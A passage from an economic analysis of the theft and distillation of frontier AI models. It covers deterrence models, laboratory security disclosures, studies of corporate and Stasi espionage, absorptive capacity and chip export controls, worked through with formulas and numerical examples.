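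In the theft model, the thief's spending also rises and then falls as protection increases. But here the attacker can reduce the value of defences the owner has already bought. The owner benefits from testing its own systems with AI, but *The Adversarial Discount* argues that this can't remove the problem entirely. Attackers can adapt at once, while defenders have to repair systems without breaking them or taking them offline.

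The model's main result concerns a defender with many weak points, such as one that must divide a fixed capacity to examine security alerts among ten parts of its network. If examining an alert improves detection only in the part where it occurred, the attacker's advantage is ten times what it would be with a single part. If it also helps half as much in each of the other parts, the advantage is 1.8 times as large. If it helps equally in every part, the attacker gains nothing from there being ten. A laboratory may therefore gain more from combining information from its cloud accounts, office network and staff entrances than from better protection for any one of them. This would not prevent a break-in at a supplier, such as the theft of training data from Mercor, but it could help to catch an intruder who later used the stolen material.

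*The Adversarial Discount* extends its reasoning to many defenders informally, without a full derivation. Each defender gains by making itself a less attractive target than the others, so part of its spending just moves the attack elsewhere. Defenders also share too little information about attacks, because most of the benefit goes to others. This complicates the case for subsidies, because a government gains little by paying one US laboratory to divert a thief to another but gains a lot if all of them become better at detecting the same thief.

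The model covers cyberattacks in general rather than the theft of model weights specifically, but its treatment of very valuable targets is still relevant. If the prize is large enough, a state that can no longer mount a complex attack will switch to simpler methods instead of giving up. A modeller who finds that protection has deterred hacking should therefore check whether the thief could bribe an employee instead.

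### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 give some idea of what a developer gives up to protect its technology. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a new frontier model to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights. The company disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which it first filed in October. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

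On 30 November, Amodei announced what is probably the same delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Johnson describes the delay as a pause in the model's release. Anthropic separately paused some releases, but those pauses were meant to improve its defences against misuse and have little to do with theft.

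None of these disclosures puts a dollar figure on security. The delay and the staff transfers also serve alignment, so a modeller can't count them entirely as d. Money is unlikely to be the main constraint, and skilled staff and time are probably scarcer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion and its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The $4 billion that full deterrence costs in the example would be about 3 percent of those funds.

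Public filings are also a poor guide to how much a laboratory is willing to give up. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and wouldn't slow down on its own. About a month later, Anthropic announced a delay that no law required.

Investors didn't seem to mind, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that security is cheap, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking, which the company hadn't confirmed, were circulating that weekend and may have affected the price.

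US models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average, and a six-week delay is about a fifth of that. If only Anthropic delays, the US lead probably shrinks by much less than six weeks, because OpenAI and Google can keep going, but Anthropic may lose customers to them. A laboratory that delays on its own can therefore lose more from the delay than the country does, which gives it another reason to buy too little security. A rule that delayed every US laboratory would remove this disadvantage, but it would shorten the US lead by the full six weeks.

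## How the risk of theft changes investment in frontier research

An owner who can't fully protect a technology may also spend less on developing it. Let ρ be the fraction of the technology's value that its owner loses in a theft, so that L = ρV. On average the owner keeps a fraction 1 − ρq of the value, so the risk of theft works like a tax on the results of research.

Suppose that research has diminishing returns, and that I dollars of it produce a technology worth B√I, where B is a constant. The owner's expected profit is:

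(1 − ρq) × B√I − I

The owner does best to invest until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens at I = (1 − ρq)²B²/4. Without the risk of theft it would invest B²/4, so the risk cuts investment to (1 − ρq)² of that amount. If a theft would take 60 percent of the value and has a 50 percent chance of happening, the owner invests 0.7², or 49 percent, of what it would invest without the risk.

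For example, a laboratory would spend $10 billion to develop a technology worth $20 billion if theft were impossible, but the risk of theft reduces its spending to $4.9 billion and the technology's value to $14 billion. Spending falls by about half, but value falls by only 30 percent, because the laboratory cuts its least productive research first.

The exponent of 2 comes from assuming that value grows with the square root of investment. If value grew with I^0.3, so that returns diminished faster, investment would fall only to 60 percent of the secure amount. If it grew with I^0.8, investment would fall to 17 percent. A modeller therefore needs to estimate how fast the returns to research diminish, as well as ρ and q.

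For a model to show research declining gradually as the risk of theft rises, the loss L also has to grow with the value of the technology. If a theft costs the owner $4 billion however good the technology is, the last dollar of research earns as much as it would without theft. The owner then invests either the full amount or, if the whole project is no longer profitable, nothing.

From the country's point of view, the laboratory may still be investing too much, because a stolen model can also harm other people. If that harm raises ρ to 1.2 for the country as a whole and q is 50 percent, the country would want 16 percent of the secure investment, while the laboratory chooses 49 percent. But research also benefits people who never pay the laboratory for it, which is a reason to want more.

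Bruner and Oxoby tested the effect of security on investment with 58 people over 20 rounds. In each round, two randomly matched people each divided $10 among investment, defence, attack and money they kept. When the experimenters made defence four times as effective as attack, rather than twice as effective, average investment rose from 49 to 57 percent of the budget if each invested dollar returned three, and from 51 to 61 percent if it returned five. The theoretical prediction was a rise from 60 to 70 percent in both cases.

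When defence was weak, raising the return from three dollars to five barely changed how much the players invested, although in the formula above a higher B always raises investment. Hirshleifer's argument about productivity applied to the players because they could steal each other's returns.

### When a better technology invites more appropriation

In the earlier guns-and-butter example, a side four times as productive as its rival could expect an income of 83 units, while its rival could expect 167. If neither had improved its technology, each could have expected 50.

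The improvement earns the innovator 33 units, instead of the 300 it would have gained if its property were secure, and the rival gets 78 percent of the total increase. The innovator would turn down any research project that cost more than 33 units.

The innovator still gains something, so it would accept the better technology for free. Gonzalez (2005), in *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness*, showed that under some conditions it would refuse even a free improvement. In his model, two parties first choose their technologies and then divide their resources among immediate consumption, investment in production and conflict. Unlike in the benchmark, a party can respond to a more productive rival by producing less and consuming more now.

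*Public Provision of Security in an Insecure Property Rights Environment* (Basu and Bhattacharya, 2011) sets out a simplified version in which all output goes into a common pot. The table applies its equations to a case where each side has 100 units, m is 1, and both sides care equally about present and future consumption. The old technology returns one unit per unit invested, and the better one, which is free, returns 1.5. Payoffs are for one side, expressed as the steady consumption that would be worth as much to it.

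| This side's choice | Rival keeps the old technology | Rival adopts the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old technology | 35.4 | 46.4 |
| Adopt the better one | 34.2 | 43.3 |

Each side is better off with the old technology whatever its rival does, so both keep it and get 35.4. Both would get 43.3 if they adopted the better technology.

If only one side adopts the innovation, it raises its productive investment from 25 units to 35. Its rival cuts its productive investment from 25 units to 9, consumes more, spends slightly more on fighting and takes 55 percent of the contested output.

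Gonzalez summarises the conditions for this result in *The use of coercion in society*. Property has to be insecure enough, which means protection can't be much more effective than predation. Each side also has to commit to its technology before the conflict. If m is 1, both sides choose the worst technology available. If m is lower, there are other equilibria in which one side has more power, but the choice of technology is still inefficient.

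The size of the improvement also matters. Basu and Bhattacharya's proposition applies when the sides have nearly equal resources and the technologies are nearly equally good, and it rules out only an equilibrium in which both sides adopt the best one. In the example, a side would gain by adopting a technology twice as productive as the old one even if its rival didn't, because the rival has already stopped producing and can't cut back further. Exactly one side would then adopt it, for a payoff of 35.9, and the other would appropriate some of the output, for a payoff of 55.9.

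The rival also has to know about the new technology in time to react. Basu and Bhattacharya describe the choice of technology as hidden, but in their solution each side adjusts to the other's choice. If the choice were hidden, a side would always benefit from adopting the better technology, because its rival wouldn't react. A laboratory that can keep a breakthrough secret therefore has little reason to avoid making it.

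Gonzalez finds that as m falls towards zero, the two sides spend almost nothing on predation but still choose inefficient technologies. The loss of innovation can therefore be large even when little theft is visible, so the number of known thefts may understate the problem.

Public protection can make it an equilibrium for both sides to adopt the best technology. Basu and Bhattacharya add a government that taxes both sides to pay for a guard, who makes each side's attempts at appropriation less effective by a fixed amount. But Gonzalez finds that more security can make people worse off in a growing economy. It can encourage investment, which leaves more to fight over later, and the harm from the extra fighting can outweigh the benefits of growth.

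### The same effect with copied technology

The strategic effect is weaker for a copied AI model, because its owner keeps the original. Suppose that the thief's gain rises in proportion to V and that protection is fixed. A better technology then attracts more theft spending, which raises q. If the thief responds in the best way, an extra dollar of value leaves the owner with:

1 − ρ + ρ(1 − q)/2

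With ρ at 0.6 and q at 50 percent, the owner keeps 55 cents of each dollar, compared with 70 cents if the thief didn't react. Investment therefore falls to 30 percent of the secure amount (0.55²) instead of 49 percent (0.70²).

The owner would refuse a free improvement only if this expression were negative. That requires ρ to be greater than 1, meaning that the stolen copy does the owner more damage than the technology is worth. If ρ is 1.5 and q is 50 percent, for example, each extra dollar of value leaves the owner about 13 cents worse off. A government that fears that a stolen model could be used to cripple its power grid might be in that position, but a company that worries about losing customers is not.

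The closest known case in AI is Anthropic's decision to delay training a frontier model, partly to protect its weights better. The company postponed the investment by weeks, so the case fits a temporary shortage of security better than the permanent refusal to invest that Gonzalez models.

### What happened to companies after a theft

The broadest evidence on the effects of economic espionage comes from Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2025). They used court records, government announcements and reports of hacking to collect 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets, mostly from US companies. The thief delivered the information to somebody who could use it in 126 cases, and the attempt failed in the other 38. They attribute 129 of the attempts to China. They identified 142 victims, of which 108 had detailed financial accounts because they were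 listed companies or belonged to one.

They use an event study, which lines up the victims by the year the spying began. They then compare each victim with other companies in the same industry and year, for up to ten years afterwards. This removes the effect of any boom or slump that hit the whole industry. They also check whether the victims were already falling behind in the four years before the theft, and find no sign of it.

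After a successful theft, revenue and research spending both fell by roughly 40 percent within five years, compared with what the other companies' results would suggest. The targets of failed attempts did not decline, which suggests that the spies weren't just picking companies that were already about to decline. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets for a competitor that had offered him a job, but the authorities arrested him before he could hand them over.

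The next table gives the average change over all the years after the spying began. This average is smaller than the change after five years because the damage builds up slowly. The percentages are converted from Kao and Tadepalli's estimates. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large between the two groups if success made no difference.

| | Successful theft | Failed attempt | Probability by chance |
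|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −24% | −5% | 0.3% |
| Research spending | −16% | 0% | 27% |
| Total assets | −15% | −2% | 18% |
| Intangible assets | −31% | −4% | 8% |

The evidence that theft reduces sales is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces research. The 40 percent fall in research spending may be real, but the comparison with failed attempts can't confirm it.

Kao and Tadepalli also looked at exports to find out whether other US companies made up for the victims' losses. In the December 2025 version, they estimated that US exports of the targeted kinds of product fell by 60 percent over ten years, compared with similar products that no known spy had targeted. In a March 2026 revision, they put the fall at 40 percent (Kao and Tadepalli 2026). World exports of these products fell by 10 percent in both versions. The size of the revision suggests that a modeller should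 treat the US export figure as rough.

China's exports of the same products didn't rise overall after successful thefts, which could mean that thieves gain less than owners lose. But Chinese companies may have used the stolen technology to replace imports, and export figures wouldn't include that. China's exports also rose after failed attempts, so the comparison works less well for China than for the United States. Kao and Tadepalli first thought this might mean they had overstated the harm to China's exports, but in the revision they concluded that they had probably understated it.

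The victims showed little sign of becoming more secretive. They filed at least as many patents per dollar of research spending as before and were no less likely to share patents with inventors in China. The revision adds that they didn't hire fewer Chinese science and engineering graduates relative to their revenue. The number of Asian scientists they employed fell by 50 percent, while the number of other scientists fell by 30 percent, but Kao and Tadepalli think the Asian scientists probably had better offers elsewhere. A test of more than 16,000 language features in the companies' calls with investors found two differences from the targets of failed attempts, both in style.

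Kao and Tadepalli find this lack of response puzzling. They couldn't observe internal access controls, and they doubt that companies responded mainly by tightening them. But most thieves in their account are employees, and the most direct defence against employees is to restrict what they can download. The victims may well have spent more on protection without sharing less with outsiders.

### Whether the result carries over to AI

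Kao and Tadepalli could study only publicly known thefts, and they warn that these may differ greatly from typical ones. A company that loses sales to a suspiciously similar product has a reason to look for a leak, while one that loses nothing may never notice the theft. Harmful thefts are therefore probably overrepresented among the successful cases. Comparing successful thefts with failed ones doesn't fully remove this bias, because failed attempts usually come to light when somebody catches the thief, whatever the secret was worth.

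Poor management could also explain part of the result, since a badly run company may be easier to rob and more likely to decline. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge this in the revision and report no statistically significant differences between the two groups before the spying began. With only 38 failed attempts, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Two of their results suggest that theft would do less harm in frontier AI than in the average case, because frontier AI has few leading companies and very high research spending. The revenue losses were greatest in industries that spent relatively little on research, perhaps because a stolen secret stays valuable longer there. Research spending fell only in industries with many competitors. Where a few companies dominated, the victims apparently still earned enough to keep their research going.

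However, a thief who steals model weights gets a nearly finished product, while many thefts in the data involved a single process or a price list. Distillation can also continue for years and involve several companies at once. None of the 164 cases closely resembles the theft of a frontier model. Semiconductors, the most frequent target with ten cases, are more like AI chips than AI models.

Kao and Tadepalli also describe what a company does after a theft, when it has less money to spend, whereas the investment formula describes what it does beforehand, when it only expects one. Their best evidence on expectations comes from the victims' competitors, which had reason to think spies might target them next. These companies became about 5 percent more likely to file a patent, so the threat doesn't seem to have discouraged them, although they may also have been taking advantage of a weakened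 rival.

The results can still help estimate ρ. Profit margins didn't clearly change after a theft, so a 40 percent fall in revenue implies a similar fall in profit. With ρ at 0.4 and q at 50 percent, investment would be 64 percent of the secure amount. Since harmful thefts are probably overrepresented and AI models become outdated quickly, a ρ of 0.4 looks like a high estimate rather than a central one for an ordinary commercial loss.

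### Why theft might not reduce research

Theft of a laboratory's current model can make its next model more valuable to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model earns $10 billion a year while it is unique and $4 billion once a rival has a copy. A new model would earn $12 billion while unique and $6 billion after copying. If no rival has copied the current model, the new one adds $2 billion a year. If a rival has already copied it, the new one adds $8 billion a year while it stays unique, or $5 billion on average if the rival has an even chance of copying it immediately.

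Economists call this the escape-competition effect. It depends on the new model staying unique for a while. If the rival is certain to copy the model on release day, the model again adds only $2 billion. Kao and Tadepalli read the fall in research spending as evidence that the loss of profit usually outweighs this effect, but that fall is their less certain result, so it doesn't settle which is larger.

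A laboratory may also earn back its costs before a stolen copy of its model appears. The table assumes that a model brings in steady revenue for twelve months and that a copy takes 60 percent of whatever revenue remains. It shows investment as a share of what the laboratory would invest if there were no risk of theft.

| When the copy arrives | ρ | Investment if q = 50% | Investment if q = 100% |
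|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 0.60 | 49% | 16% |
| After 3 months | 0.45 | 60% | 30% |
| After 7 months | 0.25 | 77% | 56% |
| After 10 months | 0.10 | 90% | 81% |

A delay of seven months, the average gap between US and Chinese models, more than halves the loss. If the rival would have caught up after seven months without the theft, the theft costs only the revenue lost before then. A 50 percent chance of theft on release day would then reduce investment to 59 percent of what it would be without theft, rather than 49 percent.

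Current spending suggests that copying has not stopped frontier research. Anthropic had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Eight months earlier, it had published evidence that Chinese companies were systematically distilling its models. Either the company expects to recover its costs despite the copying, or it thinks falling behind would be worse than failing to recover them.

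But theft can reduce investment even when spending is high. In the investment formula, an increase of 50 percent in B, perhaps because more customers want AI, raises the secure investment by 125 percent. If the risk of theft then goes from zero to the level in the first example, it cuts investment by half, but investment still ends up 10 percent higher than it started. Someone who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that theft was harmless.

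Most of Anthropic's commitments are also for computing power, which a distiller can't copy. A laboratory can sell access to its computing power or use it to serve customers even if a rival has its research secrets. The risk of theft could therefore shift money from new training methods to data centres without reducing total investment. Gonzalez finds a similar shift in a model with two industries. The more productive industry attracts relatively more predators, so the less productive one is safer and attracts relatively more producers.

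### Telling the two effects apart

Testing whether theft discourages or stimulates research requires a change in the risk of copying that is unrelated to demand for AI. One example would be a new defence that made one laboratory's models much harder to distil while its competitors' models remained exposed. If the risk of theft discourages research, the protected laboratory should raise its budget for training methods and other easily copied work relative to its competitors. If rivalry has the stronger effect, the laboratory should feel less pressure and raise that budget by less than its competitors do, or even cut it.

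The modeller would have to look at planned budgets soon after the risk of theft changed, before the change affected revenue. Otherwise, a laboratory that cut research because it was short of money would look like one that no longer found research worthwhile. For the same reason, laboratories with plenty of cash make the best test cases. They would also have to report spending on research separately from spending on computing power for customers.

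A simpler measurement would narrow the dispute even without such a change. If laboratories disclosed what share of a model's lifetime revenue they earn before a comparable copy appears, a modeller could calculate an upper limit for ρ. If that share were 90 percent, a copy that took all the remaining revenue would cost the owner a tenth of the total, and a laboratory certain to face such a copy would invest 19 percent less. If the share were 30 percent, the laboratory would invest 91 percent less, and it would need a strong escape-competition effect to keep investing near its former level.

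## Whether stolen technology replaces domestic research or requires it

A trailing state that can steal a finished technology has less reason to fund its own research. But if it needs its own researchers to make use of what it steals, cutting their budget also makes theft less rewarding.

Economists used to think research produced only new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that companies also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They developed the idea in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defining absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. They think this ability depends mostly on what a company already knows.

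A company needs to do more of its own research to absorb outside knowledge when that knowledge is complex, builds on many earlier findings, changes quickly or exists mostly in people's heads. At the other extreme, anyone can use the knowledge without special expertise, so the company's own research makes no difference to what it can absorb.

To test the idea, Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units of US companies from 1975 to 1977. They couldn't measure directly how hard knowledge was to learn, so they assumed that companies find basic science harder to use than applied science. Research managers rated the relevance of each science on a seven-point scale. Each extra point for a basic science was associated with research spending higher by 0.19 percent of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending lower by 0.08 percent of sales. Computer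 science, though an applied science, resembled the basic ones, perhaps because it was advancing so fast.

Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a company can buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts, because newcomers take a long time to learn how the company works. They also describe "lockout", in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which discoveries matter, and catching up becomes more expensive every year.

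### Two versions of the thief's payoff

Let B be the trailing state's budget and x the part it spends on research, so that x = B − T. If stolen technology simply adds to the state's own results, the expected payoff is:

x + qv

If the state needs research to use what it steals, the payoff becomes:

x + qv × x/(x + k)

The constant k is the amount of research at which the state can use half the value of the stolen technology. When k is zero, the second formula becomes the first, which is Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case.

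The table uses the values from the earlier illustration (v = $20 billion, d = $4 billion and θ = 1) and sets k at $5 billion. The gain is the increase in the state's expected payoff compared with spending everything on research.

| Budget | Theft spending if research isn't needed | Gain | Theft spending if research is needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion (100%) | $4.7 billion | $0.3 billion (13%) | Under $0.1 billion |
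| $5 billion | $4.9 billion (99%) | $6.1 billion | $1.2 billion (24%) | $0.8 billion |
| $10 billion | $4.9 billion (49%) | $6.1 billion | $2.3 billion (23%) | $2.1 billion |
| $20 billion | $4.9 billion (25%) | $6.1 billion | $3.5 billion (17%) | $3.7 billion |

When theft requires research, the poorest state is no longer the most inclined to steal. It spends the smallest share of its budget on theft and gains almost nothing. A state with a budget below $1.25 billion wouldn't steal at all. The richest of the trailing states gains the most, so theft widens the gap between them.

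The price of stopping theft now also depends on the thief's budget, B. This deterrence level falls from θv to θv × B/(B + k), which is $5.7 billion for the state with a $2 billion budget and $16 billion for the one with $20 billion. If using stolen technology required no domestic research, it would be $20 billion for both.

Both versions assume a fixed budget, so every dollar spent on theft comes out of research. If the government can raise the budget, successful theft may increase research. In the second version, another dollar of research is worth 1 + qvk/(x + k)² dollars. With q at 50 percent and x at $5 billion, that is $1.50, compared with $1 if there is nothing to steal. Better security in the leading state could then reduce the trailing state's research, whereas in the first version it would shift money back into research.

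Cohen and Levinthal found some support for this effect. In two of the four industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, companies spent more on research where more knowledge leaked between competitors.

### East Germany's espionage records

The best evidence on what a state gains from stealing technology comes from the Stasi, East Germany's security service. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) uses the Stasi's database of scientific and technical information from informants in the West. The 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data and method at length.

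The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with its source, date of arrival and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industries. They estimated how much the information that arrived over three years changed the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three. Productivity here means the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They controlled for patents, the initial gap, lasting differences between industries and changes that affected all industries at once.

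The estimate could still be wrong in either direction. A burst of West German innovation would widen the gap while giving spies more to steal, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. Or the Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of information that had little to do with the Stasi's current priorities. One test used only the part of the flow they could predict from the informants already in place in 1970. Another used the disappearance of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effects were about 1.3 and 2.5 times the main estimate, but too imprecise to rule out that all three are equal. They also found that the information had no clear effect on the gaps between West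 Germany and 18 other developed countries, which didn't receive it.

The 2020 article concludes that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper puts East German productivity at about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, so without espionage it would have been about 30 percent. The working paper estimated a loss of only about 6 percent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

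Espionage had almost no effect on West German productivity, probably because East and West German companies hardly competed. In the model's terms, v was large and the commercial part of L was close to zero. By contrast, Kao and Tadepalli found that recent thefts from US companies caused large losses for the victims but no overall rise in Chinese exports.

### Did the Stasi's information replace research?

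The working paper's results support both versions of the payoff. An item of information raised productivity about twelve times as much in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West as in the quarter where it was furthest behind, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received. Those industries may also have had better machines, so the result doesn't show whether the less advanced industries were limited by a lack of knowledge or of equipment.

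Most of the stolen information went to an industry that was far behind. About two thirds of the matched items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment, where West German productivity was more than five times the East German level in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that the gap would have been more than sixfold without espionage, but they apply the same average effect per item to every industry. If each item helped less in industries that were far behind, their calculation overstates how much espionage helped electronics.

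However, East German industries that received more information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced applications by about half the average rate. A result this strong would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A fall in patents may not mean a loss of useful research either. Frieling (2021), in *Innovation Under Central Planning*, found no significant relationship between East German patents and later productivity growth. According to *Beyond the Basic/Applied Distinction*, East Germany's total research spending rose from 2.8 percent of national income in 1970 to 3.4 percent in 1986, while West Germany's rose from 2.2 to 2.8 percent. Espionage may have shifted East German researchers from inventing to copying more than it changed how much the country spent on research.

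East Germany's computer industry shows the limits of copying. By 1970, East German experts had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered technology and samples in 1988. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, says East German espionage reached its limits with advanced computing of this kind. Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

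In the model, a technology that is harder to reproduce has a higher k. If k rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, the state with a $10 billion budget cuts its theft spending by half, to about $1.2 billion, and its gain falls from $2.1 billion to $0.5 billion.

The Stasi's spying also cost little compared with its returns. The foreign intelligence service's last chief put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The comparison leaves out whatever factories spent on turning documents into products, which is the cost that k represents. It also doesn't show that more spying would have been worth the money, because nearly all the benefit seems to have come from a small number of items, and the Stasi rated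 fewer than 3 percent of the items it assessed as very valuable.

Historians have generally judged the programme less favourably. Macrakis argues that it ultimately failed, and Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the career of one of East Germany's most capable spies to question whether it succeeded operationally or mattered economically. The programme could have raised productivity by 15 percent and still failed if its purpose was to make East Germany a leader in microchips.

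### France also took the people

Eighteenth-century France had more lasting success. From 1730 to 1800, a French government programme bribed British inventors and entrepreneurs to bring their expertise to France. *You Only Weave Twice* (Caprettini 2026) finds large gains in industry and innovation that persisted into the nineteenth century.

An inventor who moves abroad brings the technology and much of the knowledge needed to use it. In the formula, hiring an inventor raises the chance of success and lowers k. According to the book description of *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (Harris 1998), France sought Britain's skilled workers as well as its technology, particularly in the new industries that ran on coal.

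French inventors could learn from these arrivals. Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta, in *British-French Technology Transfer from the Revolution to Louis Philippe (1791–1844)*, find that patents were of relatively high quality if the inventor was British, or was French with personal connections to British inventors. But Caprettini measures results that appeared decades later, and a trailing state that steals technology to match a model released this year can't wait that long, so Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about buying expertise still apply to it.

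### What each kind of AI theft requires

Theft comes closest to replacing research when the stolen technology is a model's weights. The weights file contains all of the knowledge. Engineers who can run one large model can probably run another without understanding how its developers trained it, so k is small for that use.

The value of stolen weights doesn't last, however, because a state that only runs them has the same model a year later, while the leader has a new one. To improve the stolen model, the state needs researchers, and if it has let its laboratories decline, it has to steal again. This resembles lockout, except that each successful theft can hide the decline for a while.

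Research secrets have a much higher k. Someone who has never trained a large model is unlikely to know which training tricks in a stolen archive matter, or how to adapt them to a different model. The thief also needs enough computing power to test them.

Distillation needs a capable base model, because a weak model learns little from a better model's outputs. Running a distillation campaign also takes skill. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies switched automatically to another access route when one was blocked, and built systems to detect whether a US laboratory had tampered with its model's answers. They also collected material for several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A company without a serious research team would struggle to do any of this.

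The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own code. In this case, access to a US model makes the company's own engineers more productive, so it is an input to research and doesn't replace it.

Chinese laboratories clearly have absorptive capacity. SCSP, which is very critical of their distillation, acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains. It cites a benchmark index from the research group Epoch AI on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 158 and Claude Fable 5 scores 163. Moonshot probably didn't get that close by copying alone, though the scores don't prove this.

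The agencies insist that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. That distinction means little if theft requires research. In the second version of the payoff, the state with a $20 billion budget would lose about 30 percent of its payoff without stolen technology, but it would lose everything without its own research, because it could no longer use what it stole. The two contributions therefore add up to more than 100 percent. Someone who measures only what happens when distillation stops could correctly report that it accounts for 30 percent of the result, but would be wrong to conclude that research contributes only the other 70 percent.

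### Chips as the other requirement

A thief also needs computing power, which determines how widely it can use the technology once it has the research skill to use it at all. Suppose the stolen weights would be worth $20 billion to a state if it could run as many copies as it wanted, but it has only a quarter of the chips it would need to do so. If value is proportional to the number of copies, v falls to $5 billion. With d still at $4 billion and no need for research, the state cuts its theft spending from $4.9 billion to $0.5 billion, and the chance of theft drops from 55 to 11 percent. Stopping theft altogether would take $5 billion of protection instead of $20 billion.

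Stolen weights are often valuable even if the thief can run only a few copies. A military hacking unit may need only a few servers, while a company serving millions of customers needs many chips. A chip shortage therefore reduces the commercial value of stolen weights far more than their value for a small, important task.

China appears to be short of chips rather than electricity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The 7 percent compares two individual sites, so a modeller can't use it as the fraction of the chips China would need that it already has. But it suggests that a Chinese laboratory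 would have trouble running stolen weights on the scale that their American owner does.

### Export controls

Restricting chip exports may not discourage theft, because the trailing state also needs chips for its own research. In the earlier formula for theft spending, a fall in r, the return on a dollar of research, encourages theft just as a fall in v discourages it. The table shows what happens if a chip shortage cuts r, v or both to a quarter of their original values, assuming that the state has a large enough budget and can use what it steals without research.

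| What the shortage reduces | v | r | Theft spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 billion | 1 | $4.9 billion | 55% |
| Value of stolen technology | $5 billion | 1 | $0.5 billion | 11% |
| Return on research | $20 billion | 0.25 | $13.9 billion | 78% |
| Both | $5 billion | 0.25 | $4.9 billion | 55% |

How a chip shortage affects the value of stolen AI technology depends on what is stolen. Weights for a mass-market service lose much of their value without chips to run them. A secret method for training a model with less computing power keeps its value or becomes more valuable, so tighter chip controls probably shift theft towards such methods. Developing a frontier model usually takes far more computing power than running a few copies of one, so a shortage may hurt the trailing state's research more than its small-scale use of stolen weights.

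Export controls are therefore better at limiting what a thief can do with a stolen model than at deterring theft. They reduce L for harms that require many copies of the model, such as lost sales, but the owner may still need as much protection as before, or more.

East Germany's experience fits this. Glitz and Meyersson describe its industrial espionage as largely a response to the Western trade embargo. The flow of stolen information began to rise in 1979, kept growing as the West tightened the embargo in the 1980s, and peaked at 15,658 items in 1988. The timing doesn't prove that the embargo caused the increase, because East Germany had also decided in the 1970s to become a leader in computing.

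The embargo on East Germany doesn't seem to have made each stolen item more useful. Glitz and Meyersson expected spying to bring larger benefits in industries where East Germany imported much less than West Germany, since it could replace the missing trade, but they found no clear difference. Their explanation is that stolen know-how is worth more when a country can't buy the product but harder to use when it can't buy the equipment either, and that these effects cancel out. A chip embargo could have the same two effects on stolen AI secrets.

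If stolen technology requires domestic research, export controls can also reduce what the trailing state gains from later thefts, because they make its research less productive and erode its absorptive capacity over time. But researchers who are short of chips can also learn to do more with fewer, which would lower k for any stolen method that saves computing power. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

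### Who is likely to steal

A state that is further behind has more to gain from each theft but is less able to use what it steals. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) describes the same tension in economic growth. Countries that are further behind can make bigger jumps by imitating, but imitation is an investment, and a country far behind needs more skilled workers to manage it.

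As a rough illustration, suppose that a state's own technology is a fraction a of the leader's, that the possible gain from theft is 1 − a, and that the state can use a fraction a of that gain. The usable gain, a(1 − a), is 0.09 for a state at 10 or 90 percent of the leader's level and peaks at 0.25 for a state at 50 percent, which therefore has the strongest incentive to steal. The East German results suggest that the peak may lie closer to the leader's level, at least when the thief steals documents and has to build the product itself.

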